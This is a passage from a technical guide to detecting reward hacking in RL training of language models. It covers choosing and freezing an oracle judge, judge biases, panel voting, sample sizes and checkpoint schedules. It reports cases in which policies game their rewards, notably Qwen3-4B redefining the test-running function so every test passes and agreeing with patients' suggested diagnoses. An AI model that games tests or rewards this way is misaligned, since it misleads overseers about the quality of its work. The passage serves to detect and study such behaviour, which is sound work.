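Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a panel of nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. It therefore makes sense to compare a panel with its best member before using it.

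The most direct way to test whether the oracle is independent of the training judge is to take a set of labelled answers, find the criteria that the training judge wrongly credits, and count how many of them the oracle rejects. High overall accuracy doesn't show independence. If the training judge wrongly credits 10% of all criteria, an oracle that errs on only 5% could still repeat half of those mistakes.

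### Self-preference and length bias

The oracle's relation to the policy also matters, because language models tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on tasks whose criteria a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had written the answer. On HealthBench, where the criteria call for judgement, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

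A judge may also rate its own family's answers highly because they are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. Comparing how different judges rank the same answers can help separate favoritism from quality. In the medical comparisons of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers.

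A constant bias in the oracle does less harm to a reward gap measurement than a changing one. If the oracle adds the same bonus at every checkpoint, its curve shifts up and keeps its shape. But training changes a policy's style, and if the answers come to look less like the model family's usual writing, the bonus could shrink and the oracle score could fall with no loss of quality. These studies did not track the bias through a training run, so it is safer to choose an oracle from a different family than the policy.

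Length bias is a more obvious danger, because answers often get longer during training. In the weak-verifier runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, average length grew 4.1-fold in medicine and 2.4-fold in science. An oracle biased toward long answers would score these answers too highly, and the reward gap would look smaller than it should.

Recent papers report different amounts of length bias in language-model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found it in all five judges it tested, all of them 2026 models, although the position bias seen in older judges had almost disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found hardly any in its 21 judges, with every value below 0.011, but it used only one benchmark and one way of measuring length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close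 to neutral.

Because these results are mixed, developers should test the judge they intend to use. They can pad some good answers with filler, which should not raise the score, and cut essential content from others, which should lower it. The judges in *Judging the Judges* mostly passed the test with missing content, preferring the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so the padding test is more informative.

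### Absolute or pairwise scores

An oracle can give each answer an absolute score by itself, or it can pick the better of two answers in a pairwise verdict. Absolute scores are easier to use here because, if the oracle's scale matches that of the training reward, the reward gap is the difference between the two scores.

A judge can be more sensitive when it compares answers in pairs than when it scores them one at a time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that when answers were scored one at a time, the scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the reward range. The company got better results by having its reward model compare each answer with a fixed opponent.

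A pairwise oracle also needs a fixed opponent, such as the starting model's answer to the same prompt. It produces a win rate, and subtracting a win rate from a rubric score makes little sense, so the developer has to compare the directions of the two curves instead. Once the policy beats the opponent in nearly every comparison, the win rate can no longer show improvement. Reflection AI uses six opponents, ranging from weak to strong, in its evaluations. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most position bias.

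### The training rubric or no rubric

Giving the oracle the training rubric isolates judging error, while withholding it also tests whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones. The two setups can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier judges compare the final medical policy trained with the strong verifier against its starting model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

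However, the prompt without a rubric still told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Some of the preference for the starting model may come from that instruction. Even without a rubric, an oracle depends on how its prompt is worded.

By contrast, removing the rubric made little difference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where judges with and without five general criteria agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs. A likely reason is that no one had trained the models against those criteria. Agreement between the two kinds of judge on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that they will agree after hundreds of steps of training on the rubric. The best arrangement is to use the training rubric for the main oracle score, run a judge without it on a smaller sample, and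 keep the two results separate.

### How a panel should vote

A panel's voting rule determines which errors it makes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly credits 10% of the criteria an answer fails and misses 10% of those it meets. The table shows the panel's error rates in two cases: when the judges err independently, and when their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as for the frontier judges above. The correlated figures assume that shared errors affect all three judges at once.

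| Rule for crediting a criterion | Wrongly credited, independent | Missed, independent | Wrongly credited, correlated | Missed, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.6% | 17.5% |

A majority vote of the three judges is a better default for the oracle score than requiring all three to agree. Unanimity reduces wrong credit but misses many criteria that the answer meets, which lowers the oracle score and creates a reward gap at step 0, before any training. When the judges' errors are correlated, unanimity gives only slightly less wrong credit than a majority vote, with far more misses.

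Unanimity is more useful for identifying the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three judges on the panel rejected it. They also required all three to credit a criterion before it counted towards the oracle score, so criteria on which the panel split lowered that score without adding to the count of wrong credits. They used the panel's majority vote to choose a training verifier.

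### Testing the oracle on labelled answers

A few hundred labelled answers are enough to find a bad oracle. The test has five steps.

1. Draw prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and collect answers from the starting model and, if possible, from later checkpoints of an earlier run.
2. Have experts mark each answer, or each criterion, without seeing any model's verdict. Two experts should mark some of the same answers, to show how often people agree.
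3. Run the candidate oracle and the training judge on the same answers.
4. Compute each judge's agreement with the experts, its false positives (credit where the experts gave none) and its false negatives (no credit where they gave it). Then count how many of the training judge's false positives the oracle rejects.
5. If anyone has adjusted the oracle's prompt to improve these figures, repeat the test on labels that played no part in the adjustment.

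Testing the oracle on cases that weren't used to tune its prompt is important because its agreement with human labels can be much lower on those cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which works out to about 41% of the 39 cases not used for tuning.

With 300 independent labels, an agreement rate of 92% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin for the false positive rate is wider because that rate is estimated only from answers that fail. If 150 answers fail and the judge passes 10% of them, the margin is about 5 points. Labels for several criteria on one answer also give less information than the same number of labels from separate answers.

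Mahmoud and colleagues chose their training verifiers with a test of this kind, using the panel's majority vote in place of experts. They ran it on the starting model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject.

| Judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False positives: medical | False positives: science | False negatives: medical | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
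| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each subject add up to about 100%, so the error rates are shares of all criteria. The share of a judge's credits that are wrong is therefore higher than its false positive rate. If 30% of the medical criteria were met (an assumed figure), GPT-4o-mini would have credited 33.5% of all criteria, and almost a third of those credits would have been wrong.

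Agreement alone also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never missed a criterion that was met, but it wrongly credited more than a third of all the medical criteria. An oracle this lenient would approve most of what a policy gained by reward hacking. Its leniency might partly reflect family preference, because the answers came from another Qwen model, but these figures can't distinguish that from general leniency.

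High agreement with a panel may only mean that a judge shares the panel's mistakes, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts. They used 100 prompts per subject, which gave about 3,200 labelled criteria in each, and a measure called macro-F1. With TP and TN for correct passes and correct fails, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error, it is

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FP + FN}\right)$$

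Macro-F1 gives passes and fails equal weight, so a judge that always returns the more common verdict scores poorly. If 70% of criteria were unmet, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the experts 70% of the time but score only 41 out of 100 on macro-F1.

The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement that other studies have found between human graders. GPT-4o-mini, the weak training verifier, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so experts also placed it below the panel, though the difference was small. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2 and 80.1, no worse than the panel members. The panel's scores stayed close to the strong verifier's throughout training, but the two were comparable judges by this measure, so their agreement is weaker evidence against reward hacking than approval from a better judge would be.

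### Why a good result may not last

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their expert test used answers from GPT-4 models, and that its prompts and rubrics differed from those in the training runs. The test shows that the panel can apply rubrics competently, but not that it stays accurate on the answers a policy gives late in training. Testing on the starting model's answers has a similar drawback, because they contain few of the tricks that training will later favour.

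To measure how much a judge's accuracy can change during training, Wang set each judge's threshold at step 0 so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted. The table shows the results for a policy with half a billion parameters.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at step 0 | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
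| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Larger Qwen judges remained more reliable than smaller ones, but size did not predict reliability well across model families. The Llama, OLMo and 3-billion-parameter Qwen judges started with almost the same error rate and ended with error rates between 76% and 89%, so the test at step 0 could not have predicted their final ranking.

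These judges also supplied the training reward, so the policy was learning to exploit them directly. An oracle outside the training loop should lose less accuracy because the policy isn't trained on its scores, unless it shares the training judge's weaknesses. Wang did not test that case.

Developers can get some warning before the run by using best-of-n selection to imitate training with less compute, and having experts label the selected answers as well. Best-of-n selection doesn't move as far from the starting model as reinforcement learning can, so experts should still label a fresh batch of answers from the middle of the run.

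### Freezing the oracle

A change in the oracle during a run can look like a change in the policy. The developer should therefore fix the judge's exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and parser (the program that turns the judge's reply into a score) before the first checkpoint. For a model used through a commercial API, a dated version is safer than a general name, because the provider may later point the general name to a newer model. Mahmoud and colleagues used the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025 for their HealthBench scores.

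The parser deserves its own test, particularly when it also reads the policy's answers. Wang's policies had learned to put the final number after a marker of four hash signs. In one setting, 73% to 95% of answers contained the marker during the first 50 steps, but at most 2% did during the next 50. A parser that required the marker would have shown a collapse in accuracy. Wang's parser took the last number in the answer when the marker was missing, but it still made mistakes. He checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the parser had marked wrong, mostly from settings where the format had drifted, and found that 5.7% were parser errors. Length limits can cause similar problems. Wang's judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of a solution, which does no harm until solutions grow longer than that.

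Freezing an oracle makes it harder to keep it accurate as the policy changes. Reflection AI favours regular updates, and every two weeks it collects new human labels on 200 to 300 prompts, using answers from its latest checkpoints and from comparable outside models. Five annotators compare each pair of answers, and the label is the average of the three who agree most. The company uses these labels to recalibrate its evaluation judge, which is separate from the reward model used in training. When people compared answers from early checkpoints, they cared most about coverage of the question, but focus became more important later, so a judge calibrated only at the start would have overvalued coverage.

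In Reflection AI's first version of the training recipe, the evaluation score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The evaluation judge predicted that people would prefer the finished model to a rival, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and the actual rate among human raters was 56.3%. However, the judge and the reward model are not fully independent, because Reflection AI calibrates both on human labels from the same programme, so a bias among the annotators could affect both.

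Developers can update the oracle and still compare scores across checkpoints if they save every answer from every checkpoint. When they update the oracle, or when a provider retires the model behind it, they can rescore all the saved answers with the new version and redraw the whole curve, so that every point comes from the same judge.

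## Choosing the prompts, the sample size and the checkpoints

After freezing the oracle, the developer still has to decide which prompts the policy will answer, how many to use, and at which training steps. Random noise can hide a real change if the sample is small, and even a large sample won't reveal a trick unless it includes prompts on which the trick works.

### Training prompts and held-out prompts

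The monitoring set can use the run's training prompts or held-out prompts, which the developer sets aside beforehand. Held-out prompts are the better default, because a policy may improve on its training prompts simply through repeated attempts at them. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy generated 80 answers to each training prompt.

Scoring some training prompts as well helps distinguish reward hacking from overfitting, in which the policy learns good answers to particular prompts but little else.

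| Training prompts | Held-out prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | Both scores rise | Real improvement |
| Both scores rise | Neither score rises | Overfitting to the training prompts |
| Only the training reward rises | Only the training reward rises | A general trick that exploits the reward |
| Only the training reward rises | Neither score rises | A trick tied to particular prompts, such as memorised keywords from their rubrics |

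Many runs will show a mixture of these patterns. The comparison also works only if the two groups of prompts are alike, so it is best to start with a single pool of prompts, remove near-duplicates, and then split it at random.

### A fixed set or fresh prompts

A fixed set needs fewer prompts than fresh draws to detect the same change. To see why, suppose that both scores run from 0 to 1, that the policy answers each prompt once, and that the per-prompt difference (training reward minus oracle score) has a standard deviation of 0.30. If the prompts are an independent random sample, the standard error of the reward gap at one checkpoint is

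$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{300}} = 0.017$$

and the 95% interval extends about 0.034 either side of the estimate.

Usually, though, the developer wants to know whether the gap has changed since an earlier checkpoint. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and it works equally well for two checkpoints. With one answer per prompt, it becomes

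$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt difference, $\delta$ is the smallest change worth detecting, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a prompt's differences at the two checkpoints. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a single comparison. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$. If each checkpoint is scored on fresh prompts, $\rho$ is zero.

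| Change to detect | Fresh prompts at each checkpoint | Fixed prompts, correlation 0.5 | Fixed prompts, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 560 | 280 | 110 |
| 0.03 | 1,570 | 780 | 310 |
| 0.02 | 3,530 | 1,760 | 710 |

With a fixed set of 300 prompts, the developer can therefore detect a change of about 0.05 if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation and the standard deviation of 0.30 are assumptions that the developer should replace with estimates from the first two checkpoints. The correlation will probably fall as the policy moves away from its starting point, so comparisons with step 0 will be less precise for later checkpoints.

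You can also test the whole procedure on the starting model by having it answer the monitoring set twice, scoring both batches and comparing their gaps. Nothing has changed between the batches, so a difference much larger than the standard error points to a mistake in the calculation or an unstable judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test and cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported error is 50% too small, the real uncertainty is twice as large as reported.

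One drawback of a fixed set is that its curve can look more certain than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that when every step uses the same questions, the curve wobbles only because the model's answers vary. The wobble doesn't reflect the effect of which questions were chosen, so a smooth curve could look different on another set. A standard error calculated from the per-prompt changes covers both sources of noise.

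Developers who keep adjusting the reward after looking at the same 300 prompts will also gradually tune the run to those prompts, even if the policy never trains on them. To prevent this, they can set aside a reserve of unused prompts and use it only once the gap opens, to check the result before stopping the run.

### Covering the places where a trick would work

Policies often start hacking on one kind of task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes three open environments in which Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, learns to hack without being prompted to. In the coding environment, the model solves medium and hard LeetCode problems. It earns 3 points if its code passes the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. The loophole is that its code can redefine the function that runs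 the tests so that every test passes.

Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training data reduced hacking. This may be because hacking adds less reward on easier problems. If the model solves 35% of problems and its code always compiles, an honest attempt earns 1.55 points on average, while a hack earns 3.5. On a problem that the model always solves, an honest attempt also earns 3.5, so the update doesn't favour the hack. A monitoring set made up mostly of easy problems could therefore miss hacking that is common on hard ones.

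Their medical chat environment shows that the wording of a prompt can matter as much as its difficulty. Each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is right in half of the prompts. The model earns 1 point for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. If every patient in the monitoring set had guessed correctly, a model that always agreed with the patient would look the same as one that diagnosed correctly on its own.

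Developers should group the prompts by task type, difficulty and ambiguity, and make sure the monitoring set has enough from each group. A prompt is ambiguous if competent experts could reasonably answer it differently. Two good judges will often disagree on such prompts even when there is no reward hacking, so it is better to report those results separately.

Plotting a separate curve for each stratum can reveal a problem that the overall average hides. If the gap grows by 0.30 in a stratum that makes up 30 of the 300 prompts, the overall gap grows by only 0.03, or 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. Within the stratum, the change is 5.5 standard errors. But a stratum of 30 prompts reliably reveals only changes of about 0.15 or more, and one of 50 prompts only changes of about 0.12 or more, so a few broad strata are more useful than a dozen narrow ones.

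If the developer gives a small but risky stratum more than its natural share of prompts, the overall average needs weights to correct for this. With $W_h$ the share of stratum $h$ in the training data, $G_h$ its gap, $s_h$ its standard deviation and $n_h$ its number of monitoring prompts,

$$G = \sum_h W_h G_h, \qquad \text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 s_h^2}{n_h}}$$

### Answers per prompt and sampling settings

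For a given number of oracle scores, it is usually better to add prompts than to collect more answers to the same ones. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.09 variance assumed above comes from differences between prompts, and 0.03 from randomness among answers to the same prompt. Extra answers per prompt reduce only the second part. The table gives the sample sizes needed to detect a change of 0.05 between two checkpoints, still assuming a correlation of 0.5 for single answers.

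| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Oracle scores per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 282 |
| 2 | 188 | 376 |
| 4 | 141 | 564 |
| 16 | 106 | 1,696 |

Sampling extra answers to each prompt makes sense when prompts are scarce, for example because an expert has to write a rubric for each one. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question can make a comparison much more sensitive.

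Extra answers are also worthwhile at step 0, because every later checkpoint is compared with the starting model. With 16 answers per prompt from the starting model and one from each later checkpoint, the same test needs only about 194 prompts.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent, and counting them as if they were understates the standard error of the gap. A training batch is convenient to use as a sample because its answers already have training rewards, but it may contain few prompts. In the runs of Wong and colleagues, a batch held 16 answers to each of only 16 prompts. Under the variances assumed here, the standard error for such a batch is 0.062, whereas treating the 256 answers as independent would give 0.019.

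The same problem arises when several prompts concern one document or are translations of one question. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and got about three times the naive value. Treating each group of related prompts as a unit corrects this, either with a clustered standard error or by resampling whole groups. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, handles both paired and clustered data.

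The policy should answer the monitoring prompts under the same conditions as in training, including the system prompt, length limit, any tools and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a temperature of 1.0 and at most 2,000 tokens per answer.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly across the questions between one third and 1. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its more probable answer, which raises its average score from 0.67 to 0.75 although the model hasn't changed. For monitoring, a temperature of zero can also hide a trick that training is already reinforcing, because a policy that uses the trick in 30% of its sampled answers may never use it at that temperature.

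### Rare hacks

A hack can be too rare to noticeably change the average reward gap. If 1% of answers use a trick that gets full marks for worthless work, the gap grows by at most 0.01, which is less than one standard error with 300 prompts. Someone has to read individual answers to find such a hack, starting with those on which the two scores differ most.

The sample also has to include at least one such answer. If each of $n$ answers independently has a probability $p$ of using the trick, the chance of getting at least one is

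$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a trick used 1% of the time, but only a 26% chance for a trick used 0.1% of the time. Reaching 95% for the rarer trick takes about 3,000 answers. These figures are upper bounds on the chance of catching the trick, because they assume that the oracle or a reader recognises every instance. If only half are recognised, the chance of catching the 1% trick in 300 answers falls to 78%.

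Spreading the answers over many prompts helps here too. Suppose a trick works on only 1% of prompts, and the policy always uses it on those. Sampling one answer to each of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of including the trick, but sampling ten answers to each of 30 prompts has only a 26% chance.

Developers can find rare hacks more efficiently by oversampling answers with a high training reward, because successful hacks earn a high reward. Suppose the policy writes 3,000 answers and the training reward scores them all, but the oracle can score only 300. The developer picks 150 from the top tenth by training reward and 150 from the rest. If 80% of hacks fall in the top tenth, this sample will contain about 12 instances of the trick used in 1% of answers on average, compared with 3 in a random sample of the same size. The chance of including at least one instance of the trick used in 0.1% of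 answers rises from 26% to 71%.

The plain average of this sample would greatly exaggerate how common the trick is, putting it at about 4%. The developer has to weight each group by its share of all the answers:

$$0.1 \times 8\% + 0.9 \times 0.22\% = 1\%$$

The weights make the average less precise. If the standard deviation is 0.30 in both groups, the standard error of the reward gap rises from 0.017 to 0.022, so oversampling is better as an addition to the main sample than as a replacement.

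Picking answers by their training reward creates a gap between that reward and the judge's scores even without hacking, as best-of-n selection does. The useful comparison is therefore between the top tenth of answers at the current checkpoint and the top tenth at step 0.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few oracle scores

*Prediction-powered inference* uses cheap training rewards on many extra answers to estimate the average oracle score more precisely. Suppose the training reward scores $N$ answers, and the oracle scores a random subset of $n$. In the notation of this section, the estimate that Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, describe is

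$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{F}_N - \bar{F}_n)$$

where $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average oracle score on the subset, and $\bar{F}_N$ and $\bar{F}_n$ are the average training rewards on all the answers and on the subset. Say the oracle scores average 0.60, and the training reward averages 0.72 on the subset but 0.70 on all the answers. The subset happened to contain slightly better answers than usual. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate comes down to 0.59.

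Even a badly biased training reward doesn't bias this estimate, because the bias appears in both averages and cancels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ affects only how much noise the correction removes or adds. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best value is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the training reward.

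The simplest version sets $\lambda$ to 1, which can give a noisier estimate than ignoring the cheap scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for yes/no verdicts. If the cheap judge is wrong 15% of the time, equally often in each direction, the estimate has a variance of $0.15/n$ even with unlimited cheap verdicts. Using the oracle's verdicts alone gives a variance of $0.25/n$ if half of the answers pass, but only $0.09/n$ if nine in ten do. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 also doesn't improve the estimate of the reward gap, because the result is exactly the gap on the subset.

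With the best $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the method multiplies the effective number of oracle scores by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the training reward and the oracle score across answers. At a correlation of 0.8, 300 oracle scores are worth about 830. At 0.5 they are worth 400, and at 0.2 only about 310.

Reward hacking tends to destroy this correlation. Early in a run, answers with higher training rewards are mostly better answers. Once the policy has learned to exploit the training reward, some of the highest rewards go to poor answers, and the reward becomes a poor predictor of the oracle's score. The best $\lambda$ then falls towards zero, and the estimate relies on the oracle scores alone. It stays unbiased, but the training rewards no longer reduce the number of oracle scores needed, just when the developer most needs precision. The oracle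 sample therefore has to be large enough to give that precision on its own.

Small samples cause another problem because the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few oracle scores. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed scores, the method improves on using the oracle scores alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 oracle scores and 0.06 for 300. Using the same scores to choose $\lambda$ and calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the oracle scores in half, choosing $\lambda$ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

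The method helps less when estimating the change between two checkpoints than when estimating the score of one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested it on 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, using 250 GitHub issues and treating the software tests as the reference. With 80 issues labelled for both versions, the tuned method narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only about 5%, from 14.9 to 14.2 percentage points. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the interval widened to 19.8 points. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same issues, so a cheap judge has little difference to predict. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are probably even more alike.

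Li also tested whether a correction measured on the old version could be reused on the new one. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and reuse made things worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The judges' mistakes had changed with the agent. Agents that solved more issues also had more of their failed patches accepted. These were separate agents rather than checkpoints of one run, but a policy also changes during training, so a correction measured at step 0 may no longer apply at later checkpoints. The oracle therefore has to score new answers at every checkpoint.

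### How often to check

The interval between checks limits how precisely the developer can locate the onset of hacking, and affects how much training is lost by returning to a clean checkpoint. In 200-step runs with the test-overwriting loophole, Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. It attempted the hack in fewer than 0.1% of its answers before training, but by the end about 79% of its answers to test problems were hacks. A check every 100 steps could show a clean policy at step 0 and regular hacking at step 100, with no checkpoint in between to return to.

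Wong and colleagues ran each setting with ten random seeds, and hacking emerged earlier in some runs than in others. One pilot run is therefore not enough to decide which steps can safely go unchecked. It is better to base the checking interval on the shortest transition the check must catch. To get at least two readings during a 20-step transition, the developer has to check every 10 steps.

Gradual reward hacking requires less frequent checks. In the medical and science runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward and the judge panel's scores diverged over hundreds of steps, and scoring with the panel every 25 steps was enough to show it. They ran the HealthBench test only every 50 steps, so if the measured peak was at step 200, the true peak could be anywhere between steps 150 and 250, even without noise.

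A sudden change in the gap is usually large, so a small sample can detect it. Under the assumptions above, 30 fixed prompts are enough to detect a change of 0.15. A developer could score all 300 prompts every 50 steps and a fixed 30 of them every 10 steps in between. This takes 40% more oracle scores than the full checks alone, but reduces the longest wait between a sudden change and the next check from 50 steps to 10.

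Averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints makes small samples more useful for detecting slow changes. Wang compared two training runs on 500 coding problems and found a difference of 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging also makes it harder to tell when a change began, so the unaveraged results are still needed to date it.

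Saving checkpoints more often than the oracle scores them is another precaution that adds little overhead. If the gap opens between steps 100 and 200 and the program has saved the policy every 5 steps, the developer can score the checkpoint at the midpoint, then the one nearest the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five extra checks are enough to narrow the onset to a 5-step interval, as long as the change is large compared with the noise and doesn't reverse.

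It makes sense to check more often when a reward or a set of prompts is new, and after any change to the reward or the learning rate. A sudden jump in the training reward, answer length or KL divergence is also a reason to check immediately, even if the next scheduled check is only 20 steps away. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the rule for raising an alarm has to allow for the number of checks.

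## Scoring a checkpoint and plotting the result

After choosing the oracle, the prompts and the schedule, the developer follows the same routine at every checkpoint. Each step is simple, but a small mistake can create a false gap between the two curves or hide a real one.

### The scoring pass

1. Load the checkpoint with the same generation settings as at step 0.
2. Generate an answer to each monitoring prompt, and save all the answers before scoring any of them.
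3. Score every answer with the training reward, without any penalties that the training program adds to it.
4. Score the same answers with the oracle.
5. Retry failed judge calls, and log those that fail again.
6. Put both scores on a common scale, average each, and subtract the oracle's average from the training reward's.
7. Subtract the gap at step 0.
8. Plot both averages and the change in the gap, with confidence bands.

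The third step is necessary because the reward in a training log often includes more than the judge's score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the training program deducts points from answers longer than 4,096 tokens, up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192, but the validation scores don't include this penalty. If the judge gives 0.80 to an answer of 6,144 tokens, the log shows 0.55 after the penalty. If the oracle also gives 0.55, the gap appears to be zero, although the judge overrated the answer by 0.25.

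For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues sent the training verifier and the panel the same message, with the prompt, the answer and all the criteria. Each judge returned a yes or no for every criterion, with a short explanation. Grading each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points, so one call per answer is usually enough. The explanations are worth saving because they help the developer work out later why the judges disagreed.

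Some rubrics also contain penalties, such as "is overly verbose" with a weight of −2. The judge should report whether the criterion holds, and the formula then gives credit when it doesn't:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k s_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-s_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria, weighted 5 and 3, and a verbosity criterion weighted −2. An answer that meets only the first positive criterion earns 0.7 if it is concise and 0.5 if it is verbose. If the judge returned "yes" on the verbosity criterion to mean "this answer is good" instead of "this answer is verbose", concise answers would be penalized instead of verbose ones.

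Judge calls sometimes fail because a service times out or the parser can't read the reply. In the comparison with science experts, Mahmoud and colleagues had 3,170 verdicts from GPT-5.4 but 2,968 from Claude Opus 4.6, probably because some replies were missing or unreadable. Counting failures as zeros would distort the gap. If the oracle's average is 0.50 and 6% of its calls fail, the zeros lower the average to 0.47 and add 0.03 to the gap.

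In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) leave an answer out of the paired measures if either judge fails to score it, and they cap failures at 5%. (During training, a failed call earns zero reward.) Leaving answers out can still bias the result if the judges fail more often on long answers, so the developer should also plot each judge's failure rate.

### Putting both scores on one scale

Two judges that apply the same rubric with the same formula already score on the same scale, from 0 to 1, but other pairs use different scales. Yao and colleagues, for example, trained with a reward that gave 3 points for a correct refusal, while their oracle scored answers out of 10.

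A simple remedy is to express both scores in units of their spread at step 0. With $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the mean and standard deviation of one judge's scores for the starting model's answers, each later score $R$ becomes

$$z = \frac{R - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Suppose the training reward averages 1.2 at step 0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the oracle score averages 6.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. If they later average 2.0 and 6.5, they have risen by 1.0 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the gap is 0.75. The developer has to use the same starting mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for the whole run, because recalculating them at each checkpoint would set both normalized averages to zero and erase the trend. The method is also unreliable if nearly all the starting answers get the same score, because a tiny $\sigma_0$ makes even small later changes look large.

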